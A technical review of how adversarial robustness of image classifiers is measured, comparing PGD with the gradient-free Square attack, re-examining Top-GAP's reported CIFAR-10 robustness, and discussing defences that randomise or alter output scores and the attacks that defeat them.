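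| Network | PGD, default settings | SPSA | Bandits | PGD, many restarts | Square, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 37.3% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 13.6% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, both attacks that estimate gradients did better than default PGD, but they still left between 33% and 54% accuracy on networks whose true accuracy is at most about 4%. PGD came close to that 4% only with 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to two million gradients per picture. The Square attack did about as well with a hundredth as many queries. One likely reason is that each accepted square moves pixel values across the whole permitted range at once, so the attack can jump past local optima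 where an attack that follows gradients would get stuck.

### What the comparison can establish

An attacker with full access to the network can also run the Square attack, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong. If the Square attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does under the same budget, PGD has missed adversarial examples, and masked gradients are a likely reason. The accuracy measured under PGD then overstates the network's robustness.

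If accuracy is higher under the Square attack than under PGD, the comparison gives no evidence of gradient masking, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. PGD may be finding nearly all the adversarial examples, or both attacks may be missing many of them.

When the Square attack lowers accuracy much further than PGD does, it shows only that PGD was too weak as the evaluator ran it. In the table above, the CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing keeps 27.0% accuracy under default PGD and 7.2% under Square, so default PGD clearly overestimates its robustness. But Mosbach and colleagues also ran PGD once with 400 larger steps, which left 7.0%. An evaluator who compared Square with that run would see no sign that PGD had overestimated robustness, even though 100 restarts lowered accuracy to 1.7%.

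The comparison also depends on the loss, since PGD usually uses cross-entropy and the Square attack uses the margin. The SOAR network of Ma and colleagues did worse under Square than under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but it did worst under PGD on logit differences, so its gradients were useful to an attacker who chose the right loss. A fair comparison should therefore include PGD on a margin loss, with enough steps and restarts that adding more doesn't change the result.

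Comparing average accuracies can also miss signs of gradient masking. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 50 of 100 pictures and the Square attack fools it on 45, including 20 on which PGD failed. Accuracy is 50% under PGD and 55% under the Square attack, which doesn't suggest masking, but the classifier withstands both attacks on only 30% of the pictures. It is more informative to count the pictures on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

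Uesato and colleagues made that count for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the pictures. They called this evidence "far from conclusive", but it fits the other evidence that PGD works well on such networks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a network trained with unlabelled pictures. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and SPSA rarely found a stronger change on individual pictures. These checks are weaker than the same comparison with the Square attack would be, because SPSA still relies on estimated gradients.

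A gradient-free attack can also test whether a training method still improves robustness when the attacker ignores gradients. The evaluator runs the Square attack on networks trained with and without the method. If the improvement seen under PGD disappears, it came from the way PGD works. If it persists, the method has at least made the network harder to fool with this attack too.

A small advantage for the Square attack over white-box attacks does not necessarily indicate gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square 50 times per image on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The network's accuracy fell to 92.58%, slightly below the 93.33% under the best white-box attack known at the time. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best white-box attack was slightly stronger, leaving 88.13% accuracy compared with 88.25%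 under Square. In both cases, white-box attacks had found nearly all the errors that Square found.

By contrast, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a large gap between accuracy under PGD and under Square for a defence that averages the network's output over several random points around the picture. At 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under Square. On ImageNet, it was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square.

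### One network, two budgets

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget, its gradients mislead PGD.

The Square attack needs a different procedure here, because it cannot push every pixel to a limit independently of the others. It starts with a 5-by-5 grid of patches. At each step it picks two square windows, removes its changes from one, and spends the budget this frees on a new pattern in the other. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave it up to 10,000 queries per picture and compared it with PGD and two other black-box attacks:

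| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, one run of PGD suggests that the network resists attack on 69.2% of the pictures. After a hundred runs from different starting points, the figure is still 36.0%, but the Square attack shows that the true figure is at most 2.4%. Even without the Square result, the steady fall with more runs suggests that PGD works poorly here, since an effective attack should gain little from extra starting points.

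Whether a gradient-free attack reveals masking can depend on which attack is used. Like the Square attack, SimBA tries random changes and keeps those that help, but it can't undo an earlier change. At a budget of 2.5 it left accuracy at 75.8%, higher than a single run of PGD did. An evaluator whose only check for masking was SimBA would have found no sign of it.

The same network is thus robust under the ℓ∞ budget but almost defenceless under the ℓ2 budget, even though PGD makes it look robust there. A check for masking is informative only for the kind of budget the evaluator used.

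### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers that became robust without adversarial training. The classifiers learned by trial and error. For each picture, the program picks a class, half the time completely at random and otherwise according to the network's probabilities. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and makes that class more likely in future, while a wrong one earns nothing.

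On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained with background suppression classified 88.50% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 90.74% after ordinary training. Under PGD with 250 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, its accuracy was 55.77%, compared with 5.00% for the ordinarily trained network. After a series of ℓ∞ attacks ending with the Square attack, the accuracies were 11.96% and 11.6%, so the advantage almost disappeared.

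These figures should be compared carefully because the norm changed as well as the attack. Accuracy never rises from one attack to the next, which suggests that each attack ran only on the pictures the network still classified correctly after the previous ones. If so, the Square attack itself lowered accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points for the reinforcement-learned network and 2.0 for the ordinary one. The two networks were already close under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, with accuracies of 15.76% and 13.35% respectively.

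The ℓ2 result was still badly wrong. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 size (8/255) · √3072, or about 1.74, so every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed under an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 or 7.0. Since ℓ∞ PGD brought the reinforcement-learned network down to 15.76%, its true accuracy under either ℓ2 budget can't be much higher than that. Yet ℓ2 PGD left it at 69.05% with a budget of 2.0. For the ordinary network, the two attacks give similar accuracies, 13.35% under ℓ∞ and 17.59% under ℓ2.

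A separate test supports the same conclusion using the same norm for both attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, the reinforcement-learned network correctly classified 48.84% of adversarial examples made with its own gradients, but only 8.29% of those made on the ordinary network.

Zou and colleagues also measured the gradients during the attack. In the ordinary network, gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions). In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other. Its gradients were also about one sixth as large as the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples but does not remove them.

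Zou and colleagues explain the much smaller gap under ℓ∞ by noting that ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and discards its size. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their ℓ2 attack also discards the size by rescaling each gradient to length 1. The ℓ2 attack may have been weak. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy under it, whereas the ordinary ResNet-18 that Redgrave and Czajka tested kept 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a far smaller budget. Zou and colleagues attribute their ResNet's result to its architecture, but a weak attack seems more likely.

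Masking and real robustness can also occur together. When Zou and colleagues combined reinforcement with adversarial training, the network kept 32.41% accuracy at the end of the ℓ∞ series, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. It kept that advantage under the Square attack. But under the ℓ2 budget, its accuracy was 46.91% on examples made with its own gradients and only 22.56% on examples made on the network with adversarial training alone, so PGD still overstated its robustness.

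### An apparent reversal

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, seem to apply the rule backwards. Their method is adversarial training that weakens the attack at pixels where it might change what the picture shows. They write that "accuracy under black-box attack is lower than under white-box attack", naming PGD among the white-box attacks, and conclude that the robustness isn't due to gradient masking. If the Square attack really had left a lower accuracy than PGD, that would have been evidence for masking.

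Their own measurements show the opposite. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of about 8/255 for one version of the method on each of two networks:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| PGD on a margin loss | 50.8% | 56.0% |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 56.4% | 60.9% |

The Square attack left accuracy higher than any of the three versions of PGD did. The same holds for every other version of the method that Huang and colleagues tested with Square. Only FGSM, the weakest attack in the table, left accuracy higher than Square did. The sentence is probably a mistake, perhaps from confusing accuracy with the attack's success rate.

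Read correctly, the comparison detects no masking, so the paper's conclusion is reasonable even though its stated reason is backwards. But the paper overstates the evidence when it says the comparison "demonstrates" the absence of masking. The margin loss lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by almost five percentage points compared with 20-step PGD, so accuracy under Square was well above what a better gradient attack could reach. The Square result is therefore weak evidence of how much robustness would survive a stronger attack.

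## The Top-GAP results examined

For their main test, Nieradzik and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 8/255. Both were PreAct ResNet-18s, a variant of ResNet-18 with a different order of operations inside its blocks. One had the usual design and training. The other had Top-GAP's class maps, top-k mean and ℓ1 penalty. For comparison, Nieradzik and colleagues copied figures for two adversarially trained networks from other papers:

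| Network | Training | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Top-GAP | 95.1% | 51.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial, using FGSM | 81% | – | 47.6% | – |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, standard | 84.9% | 55.2% | – | – |

A true robust accuracy of 51.7% would be remarkable. The Top-GAP network would nearly match the RobustBench average of 53.4% without training on adversarial examples, and its ordinary accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the standard network's.

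### The original argument

Nieradzik and colleagues ran these attacks mainly to show that their networks depend less on the background. For that purpose, they argue, Top-GAP only has to be more robust than a standard network. They say they aren't trying to compete with adversarial training, which they describe as slower, worse for ordinary accuracy and no help to interpretability.

The Top-GAP paper still describes its results as "close to the robustness of adversarially trained networks". That is true under PGD-20, where Top-GAP is 3.5 points behind a larger network, but under PGD-50 it is 16.3 points behind a network of the same design. These gaps are approximate because the other papers may have used different step sizes or numbers of restarts.

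The Square attack doesn't use local gradient information, so masked gradients should not affect it. Top-GAP keeps 34.3% accuracy under Square, while the standard network keeps none. From this, the Top-GAP paper concludes that the robustness is "not necessarily a result of 'shattered gradients'".

The cautiously worded conclusion is reasonable if it means only that masked gradients need not explain the whole improvement. But it doesn't address how much of the 51.7% would remain under a better attack, and the PGD-50 result shows that a large part would be lost.

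### Thirty more steps

Accuracy was 17.4 points lower under Square than under PGD-20, so on at least 1,740 of the 10,000 test pictures, Square found an adversarial example and PGD-20 did not. A gap that large is a warning sign of masked gradients.

Running PGD for 50 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy by another 20.4 points, to slightly below the accuracy under the Square attack. The gradients therefore do lead to many of the adversarial examples that 20 steps missed, and the headline figure came from an attack that had not converged. By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Huang and colleagues lost only 0.7 points when PGD went from 20 steps to 100. Nieradzik and colleagues report no results beyond 50 steps, so it is unclear where Top-GAP's accuracy would level off.

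One possible cause unrelated to masking is that PGD's steps were too small to cover the full budget before the attack ended. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) used the default PGD settings of Foolbox, a common attack library, in which each step is one thirtieth of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, 20 steps of that size can move a pixel value by at most 5.3/255, while 50 steps are enough to cover the full budget.

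Nieradzik and colleagues don't give their step size or name their software. If their steps were this small, PGD-20 was an attack with a reduced budget, and the fact that it did worse than Square is not evidence of masking. The standard network's 0.0% doesn't rule out such small steps, because the ordinary ResNet-18 that Redgrave and Czajka tested had already dropped to 0.04% at 4/255. If the steps were larger, say 2/255, PGD could have reached the limit in four steps. The need for 50 would then suggest that the loss is hard to climb, as it is when gradients are partly masked.

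Under either explanation, 51.7% is too high.

### At most 31.3%

PGD-50 gives the lowest figure, so Top-GAP's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 31.3%. It will be lower if Square fools some of the pictures that survive PGD-50. Nieradzik and colleagues report only the average for each attack, which leaves a wide range of possibilities:

- If Square fools none of the pictures that survive PGD-50, the network withstands both attacks on 31.3% of pictures.
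- If success under one attack is unrelated to success under the other, it withstands both on about 11%.
- If the attacks overlap as little as possible, it withstands both on none.

Images that survive one attack tend to survive others, so the share that survives both is probably well above 11%. Counting those images would have given the exact figure without running any more attacks.

The similar results under PGD-50 and Square do not confirm that the true figure is about 31%. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing, one long run of PGD also gave about the same accuracy as Square, but restarts cut the accuracy to about a quarter of that level. Ma and colleagues' SOAR network kept almost twice as much accuracy under Square as under PGD on logit differences.

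Top-GAP's ℓ1 term resembles logit squeezing, so attacks with restarts and attacks that use a loss based on logit differences would be useful tests, but Nieradzik and colleagues report neither.

### The rise from zero under Square

Misleading gradients alone cannot explain why accuracy under Square rose from 0.0% for the standard network to 34.3% with Top-GAP, because Square uses random search instead of gradients. The attack was strong enough to be informative, since it fooled the standard network on essentially every picture. If both networks faced the same number of queries, Top-GAP made adversarial examples considerably harder to find by random search.

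That matters in practice for an attacker who sees only the network's scores and has a limited number of queries. It is also what would happen if Top-GAP had made the network less sensitive to small pixel changes, so some real robustness is plausible. However, a network can also become harder to search at random if its scores barely respond to individual squares, even when a suitable combination of changes would fool it.

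The 34.3% is a poor estimate of how much robustness there is, because Square can be far weaker than a good gradient attack. Jung and colleagues tested all 6,466 distinct networks in a collection of small architectures, each with ordinary training. They also ran several automatic searches for the most accurate architecture. These are the average CIFAR-10 results at 1/255 for the networks that one such search selected:

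| Attack at 1/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.65% |
| Square, 5,000 iterations | 69.59% |
| FGSM | 63.95% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41.17% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 18.74% |

APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It left accuracy on undefended networks about 51 points lower than Square did. Even a single FGSM step lowered accuracy more than Square.

These figures allow a rough guess about Top-GAP. If it only reduced the network's sensitivity, an attack at 8/255 would act like a much smaller attack on an ordinary network. Square leaves the ordinary network with 69.59% accuracy at 1/255, so the equivalent budget would have to be larger than that to reach Top-GAP's 34.3%. At that larger budget, APGD would leave less than 18.74%. Top-GAP's 31.3% under PGD-50 is more than 12 points higher than this explanation predicts.

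This is only a guess, because Top-GAP also changes the network's structure, and ordinary networks differ from one another. Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18, for example, kept 39.15% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. But Square and gradient attacks normally give much closer results on adversarially trained networks than they did in Jung and colleagues' experiments. The gap of only three points for Top-GAP could mean that it resembles adversarially trained networks, or that PGD-50 was still performing badly.

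### Missing settings and the choice of k

Nieradzik and colleagues don't report the step size, restarts or number of Square queries. They also give no AutoAttack result and no CIFAR-10 result at a budget above 8/255. A reader therefore can't tell whether accuracy under Square was still falling when the queries ran out, or whether PGD reduces accuracy to zero at a large enough budget.

The Top-GAP paper also doesn't report which k was used for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a class map no larger than the image has at most 1,024 positions, and k = 1,024 would average all of them. Without the value of k, it is unclear how selective the CIFAR-10 network was.

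If they picked the best k for each attack separately, as they did for each measure elsewhere, the 51.7%, 31.3% and 34.3% could come from networks with different values of k. The main conclusions would still hold. Since 31.3% would be the best PGD-50 result for any k, no version they tested could have a higher robust accuracy. The network with 51.7% under PGD-20 could have at most 34.3% under Square, so the warning sign would remain. But the comparison between PGD-50 and Square would no longer be about a single network, so their three-point difference would mean little.

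### Larger pictures at 1/255

On five other datasets, Nieradzik and colleagues used a budget of only 1/255. They ran FGSM and PGD with 40 steps, but not Square, so CIFAR-10 is the only dataset with a gradient-free check. Four of the datasets gave these accuracies:

| Pictures | Network | Ordinary, PGD-40 | Top-GAP, PGD-40 | Top-GAP, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 30.6% |
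| COCO objects | ConvNeXt-tiny | 30.1% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| COCO objects | ResNet-18 | 8.0% | 14.2% | 39.4% |
| Wood under a microscope | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.7% |
| Wood under a microscope | ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.0% | 1.0% | 40.4% |
| Cat and dog breeds | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Cat and dog breeds | ResNet-18 | 1.6% | 10.4% | 28.1% |
| Bird species | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 14.7% |
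| Bird species | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 21.2% |
| Bird species | ConvNeXt-tiny | 3.0% | 15.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, the fifth dataset, Top-GAP kept 5.9% accuracy under PGD-40 with ResNet-18 and 1.0% with VGG11. Without the attack, accuracy was about 70% for both.

Top-GAP improved accuracy under PGD in nine of the ten cases in the table, and the average gain over all ten was about 8 points. This consistency suggests that the method does make the attack less successful, but only slightly. Nieradzik and colleagues describe the increases on other datasets as small, and acknowledge in their appendix that the method does not make models as robust as adversarial training does.

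Top-GAP keeps 31.3% on CIFAR-10 under a budget eight times as large as the one on ImageNet, and image size probably accounts for much of the difference. A 224-by-224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Under the 1/√d rule that Vaishnavi and colleagues cite, where d is the number of values, a network would withstand about one seventh of the budget on the larger images, so 1/255 there is roughly comparable to 7/255 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so there are more wrong answers for an attack to reach.

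Much greater robustness is possible at 1/255, though. With Redgrave and Czajka's method, which adversarially trains against changes to the background, a ResNet-50 reached 42.65% accuracy on bird photographs under AutoAttack. Top-GAP's best result on birds was 15.8% under PGD, a weaker attack.

The gap between the FGSM and PGD results also shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. On ImageNet, Top-GAP raised VGG11's accuracy under FGSM from 2.9% to 21.7%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared under PGD. The wood ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 40.4% under FGSM to 1.0% under PGD, even though Nieradzik and colleagues consider the method most suitable for images like these, taken with a microscope. Such drops alone don't show masking, since the ordinary networks that Jung and colleagues tested also did much better under FGSM than under PGD.

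Accuracy may fall further under attacks stronger than PGD-40. In those ordinary networks, APGD left less than half the accuracy that PGD-40 did. This may be partly because the version of PGD that Jung and colleagues describe steers each picture towards the least likely class, which is harder than causing any error.

### How much comes from the ℓ1 term

Nieradzik and colleagues also tested ℓ1 penalties without the top-k mean, using ResNet-18 on the bird photographs:

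| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 on the last map, λ = 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 3% |
| ℓ1 on the last map, λ = 1 | 63% | 15% | 6% |
| ℓ1 on all activations, λ = 0.00001 | 69% | 6% | 0% |
| ℓ1 on all activations, λ = 0.001 | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Full Top-GAP, λ = 1 | 69% | 21% | 11% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under PGD-40, so the penalty on the last map alone produced about half of Top-GAP's gain. Making this penalty ten times stronger raised accuracy under PGD from 3% to 6% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by six points. Penalising activations throughout the network gave no protection.

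Less influence from the background did not always mean more robustness. The full-strength ℓ1 penalty alone suppressed the response at the corner of the map at least as well as full Top-GAP did, yet full Top-GAP was nearly twice as accurate under PGD. Its higher ordinary accuracy explains only part of that difference, because full Top-GAP also withstood the attack on a larger share of the pictures it had classified correctly (16%, compared with about 10% for the penalty alone).

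The ablation also can't separate background suppression from the effects of smaller outputs, because the ℓ1 term can cause both. One could separate them by penalising only the positions outside the object, or by penalising the logits directly in an otherwise unchanged network. Testing each version with the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, would show whether the robustness gain appears only against attacks that do.

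### Attacking the bird or its background

A more direct test asks which pixels an attack can exploit. CUB, the bird dataset, comes with an outline of each bird. Nieradzik and colleagues used it to make two altered versions of each picture. In one, FGSM moved the bird's pixel values up or down by 1 on the 0–255 scale and left the background alone. In the other, it changed only the background. They then computed an *attack distance*:

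attack distance = error rate with the bird altered − error rate with the background altered

A positive value means that altering the bird does more damage. The distances were positive for every network, and larger with Top-GAP:

| Network | Ordinary | Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.6 points | 6.4 points |
| ResNet-18 | 2.2 points | 6.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 7.8 points | 13.2 points |

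All three networks changed in the expected direction, by 4.3 to 5.4 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the background matters less to an attacker, because the test separates the two groups of pixels, so their roles don't have to be inferred from a heatmap.

Its main weakness is that Nieradzik and colleagues report only the difference between the error rates. The Top-GAP ResNet-18 gets about 31% of pictures wrong without any attack. An attack distance of 6.5 points could mean that it gets 40% wrong when the bird is altered and 33.5% wrong when the background is altered. Altering the background would then add only 2.5 points of error, compared with 9 for the bird, so attacking the background would do little damage. But the same distance could also mean error rates of 75% and 68.5%. Altering the background would then add 37.5 points, compared with 44 for the bird, so an attacker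 could do nearly as much damage there.

A ceiling effect could also explain the small attack distances for the ordinary networks. If altering either region fools them on almost every picture, the two error rates will be similar even if one region matters more. The rates have more room to differ in a more robust network. The growth in attack distance might therefore partly reflect greater overall robustness, rather than a change in how much the network relies on each region.

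Finally, FGSM takes only one step. This matters less at such a small budget than at 8/255, but on these same bird networks, PGD with 40 steps left roughly half the accuracy that FGSM did, or less. Nieradzik and colleagues don't report the same test with PGD, or with Square confined to one region at a time. Those results would show whether the background is harder to exploit in general or only in a single step.

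### The 2025 dissertation

The abstract of the published workshop paper by Nieradzik and colleagues still gives "over 50% robust accuracy" under PGD-20 as a main result. Nieradzik's 2025 dissertation on wood identification discusses Top-GAP again but does not repeat the PGD or Square results. It explains PGD and mentions AutoAttack in a background chapter, but cites neither the Square attack paper nor Athalye and colleagues' work on obfuscated gradients.

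In the dissertation, Nieradzik credits Top-GAP with better robustness, meaning higher accuracy on unusual pictures, such as birds on new backgrounds, sketches, and photographs with noise or blur. Average accuracy over seven combinations of dataset and network rose from 44.3% to 47.0%. These tests involve no attacker, so they can't replace the missing figures. The new ablation measures only ordinary accuracy. Nieradzik doesn't withdraw the earlier claim, and the omission may simply reflect the dissertation's focus on interpretability.

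One new analysis does use adversarial changes. Nieradzik divided each ImageNet picture into a grid of nine cells, altered the whole picture with FGSM, and then restored the original pixels in every combination of cells. The *minimal path size* is the smallest number of restored cells that brings back the network's original answer. Across 500 pictures, it averaged 6.07 for an ordinary VGG11 with batch normalisation. For Top-GAP versions of that network, the average ranged from 4.33 with k = 64 to 5.46 with k = 2,048.

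The Top-GAP networks could recover their original answer while more of the picture remained altered. This is compatible with greater robustness, but the test is much easier to withstand than a real attack. It looks for the combination of cells most favourable to the network, and it computes the changes once for the whole picture, whereas an attacker who controlled only certain cells would compute the best changes for those cells.

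Pictures whose classification FGSM fails to change could also distort the average. The published procedure starts with one restored cell, so each of these pictures would normally count as needing only one. Top-GAP's VGG11 withstood FGSM on 21.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary network. If the sample included such pictures, that difference alone could account for roughly half of the drop from 6.07 to 4.33, and the lower average would partly repeat the earlier FGSM result.

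No independent group appears to have replicated the CIFAR-10 attacks or tested Top-GAP with AutoAttack. The 2024 paper is therefore the only source for Top-GAP's adversarial robustness, and 31.3% is the lowest published upper bound at 8/255.

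## When a gradient-free attack misses the problem

The Square attack doesn't use gradients, but it relies on comparing scores, because it keeps a change only if the margin falls below the lowest so far. It can therefore fail on a vulnerable network if the scores vary randomly between queries, if someone has altered them to mislead attackers, or if the queries run out too early.

### Scores that vary at random

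*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of a network's logits by a random number, redrawn for each query. This changes only the size of the reported margin. The logits keep their order, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

Suppose the multiplier is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 10 and a picture's true margin is 1.5. If the first draw is 0.6, the attack records a margin of 0.9. A good square then lowers the true margin to 1.2, but the attack keeps it only if the reported margin is below 0.9. That requires a draw below 0.75, which happens about 2.6% of the time. The attack can also keep a bad square that raises the true margin to 1.7, if the draw is close to 0.5. Each time a low draw reduces the recorded margin, later changes become less likely to beat it.

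Without the defence, Square fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on every picture at a budget of 0.05. With the defence, at multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, it succeeded on 43%. The successful attacks used an average of 92 of the 10,000 queries allowed, so most probably succeeded with the opening stripes or the first large squares. At a budget of 0.1, the success rate rose to 85%.

Randomness in a defence doesn't always stop the Square attack. Square largely broke the defence that averages a network's output over several random points, perhaps because the averaging left little noise in the scores.

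### Masked gradients in a random ensemble

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a combination that defeats both gradient attacks and the Square attack. They put a small denoising network, the *front end*, in front of an existing classifier. The front end consists of ordinary convolutional layers and a skip connection, with no rounding or other step that would obviously break the gradient.

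Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of about one millionth. The trained front end output almost the same picture it received. They also built ensembles of three such networks, with one chosen at random to handle each query.

They tested the networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18, with margins of error of up to about five percentage points:

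| Network | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Square | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end and the random draw together stop both PGD and Square. The front end alone stops only PGD. The random draw alone stops Square, but PGD still breaks the plain ensemble because its three members share an architecture, so the same adversarial examples fool them all.

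The bypass attack works because the front end barely changes the picture. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone and uses it against the whole network. The attacker must know the design to do this, and a standard set of attacks doesn't use that knowledge.

Boytsov and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack's gradient attacks that averages over randomness, followed by Square. An ensemble of vision transformers kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.1% for the best network on RobustBench at the time. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the ensemble kept 63%, compared with 59.6% for the best listed network. The samples were too small to show that the ensembles scored higher than the best listed networks, but the ensembles clearly scored as well. Under the bypass attack, the ensembles' accuracy was 1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet.

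Several observations point to masked gradients as the cause:

- Accuracy under gradient attacks fell slowly as the budget grew and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other.
- On single networks with front ends, gradient-free attacks did far better than attacks that used exact gradients. On three conventional adversarially trained networks, the order was the usual one: PGD with estimated gradients left 53% to 65% accuracy, and PGD with exact gradients left 42% to 53%.
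- Bypassing the front end removed nearly all the apparent robustness.

Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients numerically and found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01. Masking can evidently be severe even in a differentiable network whose gradients haven't vanished and look numerically normal.

Starting from an adversarially trained classifier made the masking stronger. In the next table, the Square column gives the accuracy left after the gradient attacks and Square together. For the transfer attack, Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples on the classifier alone and gave them to the complete network:

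| Network | Budget in training | After gradient attacks | After Square as well | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single | 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Ensemble | 2/255 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble | 4/255 | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble | 8/255 | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

For the single network in the top row, Square clearly reveals the masking, although it leaves accuracy almost three times as high as the transfer attack does. For the matching ensemble, Square lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points. An evaluator who compared Square with the gradient attacks would see no warning sign, even though the ensemble's true robust accuracy is at most 18.2%.

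AutoAttack detects random networks, but according to Boytsov and colleagues, it prints only a warning that users can easily miss and recommends a version that leaves out Square.

### Scores altered on purpose

A defence can mislead a score-based search without using randomness. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), changes the logits after the network has computed them. It divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the order of the margins within each one. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the output margin rise from 1 to 2, and discards the change.

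On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28 defended with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Square attack, while the undefended network kept 0.09%. But AAA hardly ever changes the predicted class, so nearly every adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended one, and the true robust accuracy is still about 0.1% at most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness, and they designed it to protect deployed systems from attackers who can see only the scores.

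An attacker who suspects the trick can keep the changes that raise the reported margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries per picture, accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin rises and falls in waves, so neither raising nor lowering it always helps the attacker. Reversing the attack in the same way lowered AAA-sine's accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%.

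Chen and colleagues' test was probably too short. Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack alternates between searching for smaller margins and larger ones, switching after ten failures in a row. This lets it climb out of one trough in the margin and down into the next. Against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ordinary Square succeeded on 45.80% of pictures and Square with Pendulum on 81.42%. The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, about 30 times as many as Chen and colleagues had allowed.

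In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used nearly the same tactic to lower AAA-sine's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet. They argue that any smooth alteration has this weakness, because each stretch of the curve can mislead a search in only one direction. Their defence makes the reported margin jump between two branches, one rising and one falling, so that an attacker can't tell which branch currently applies.

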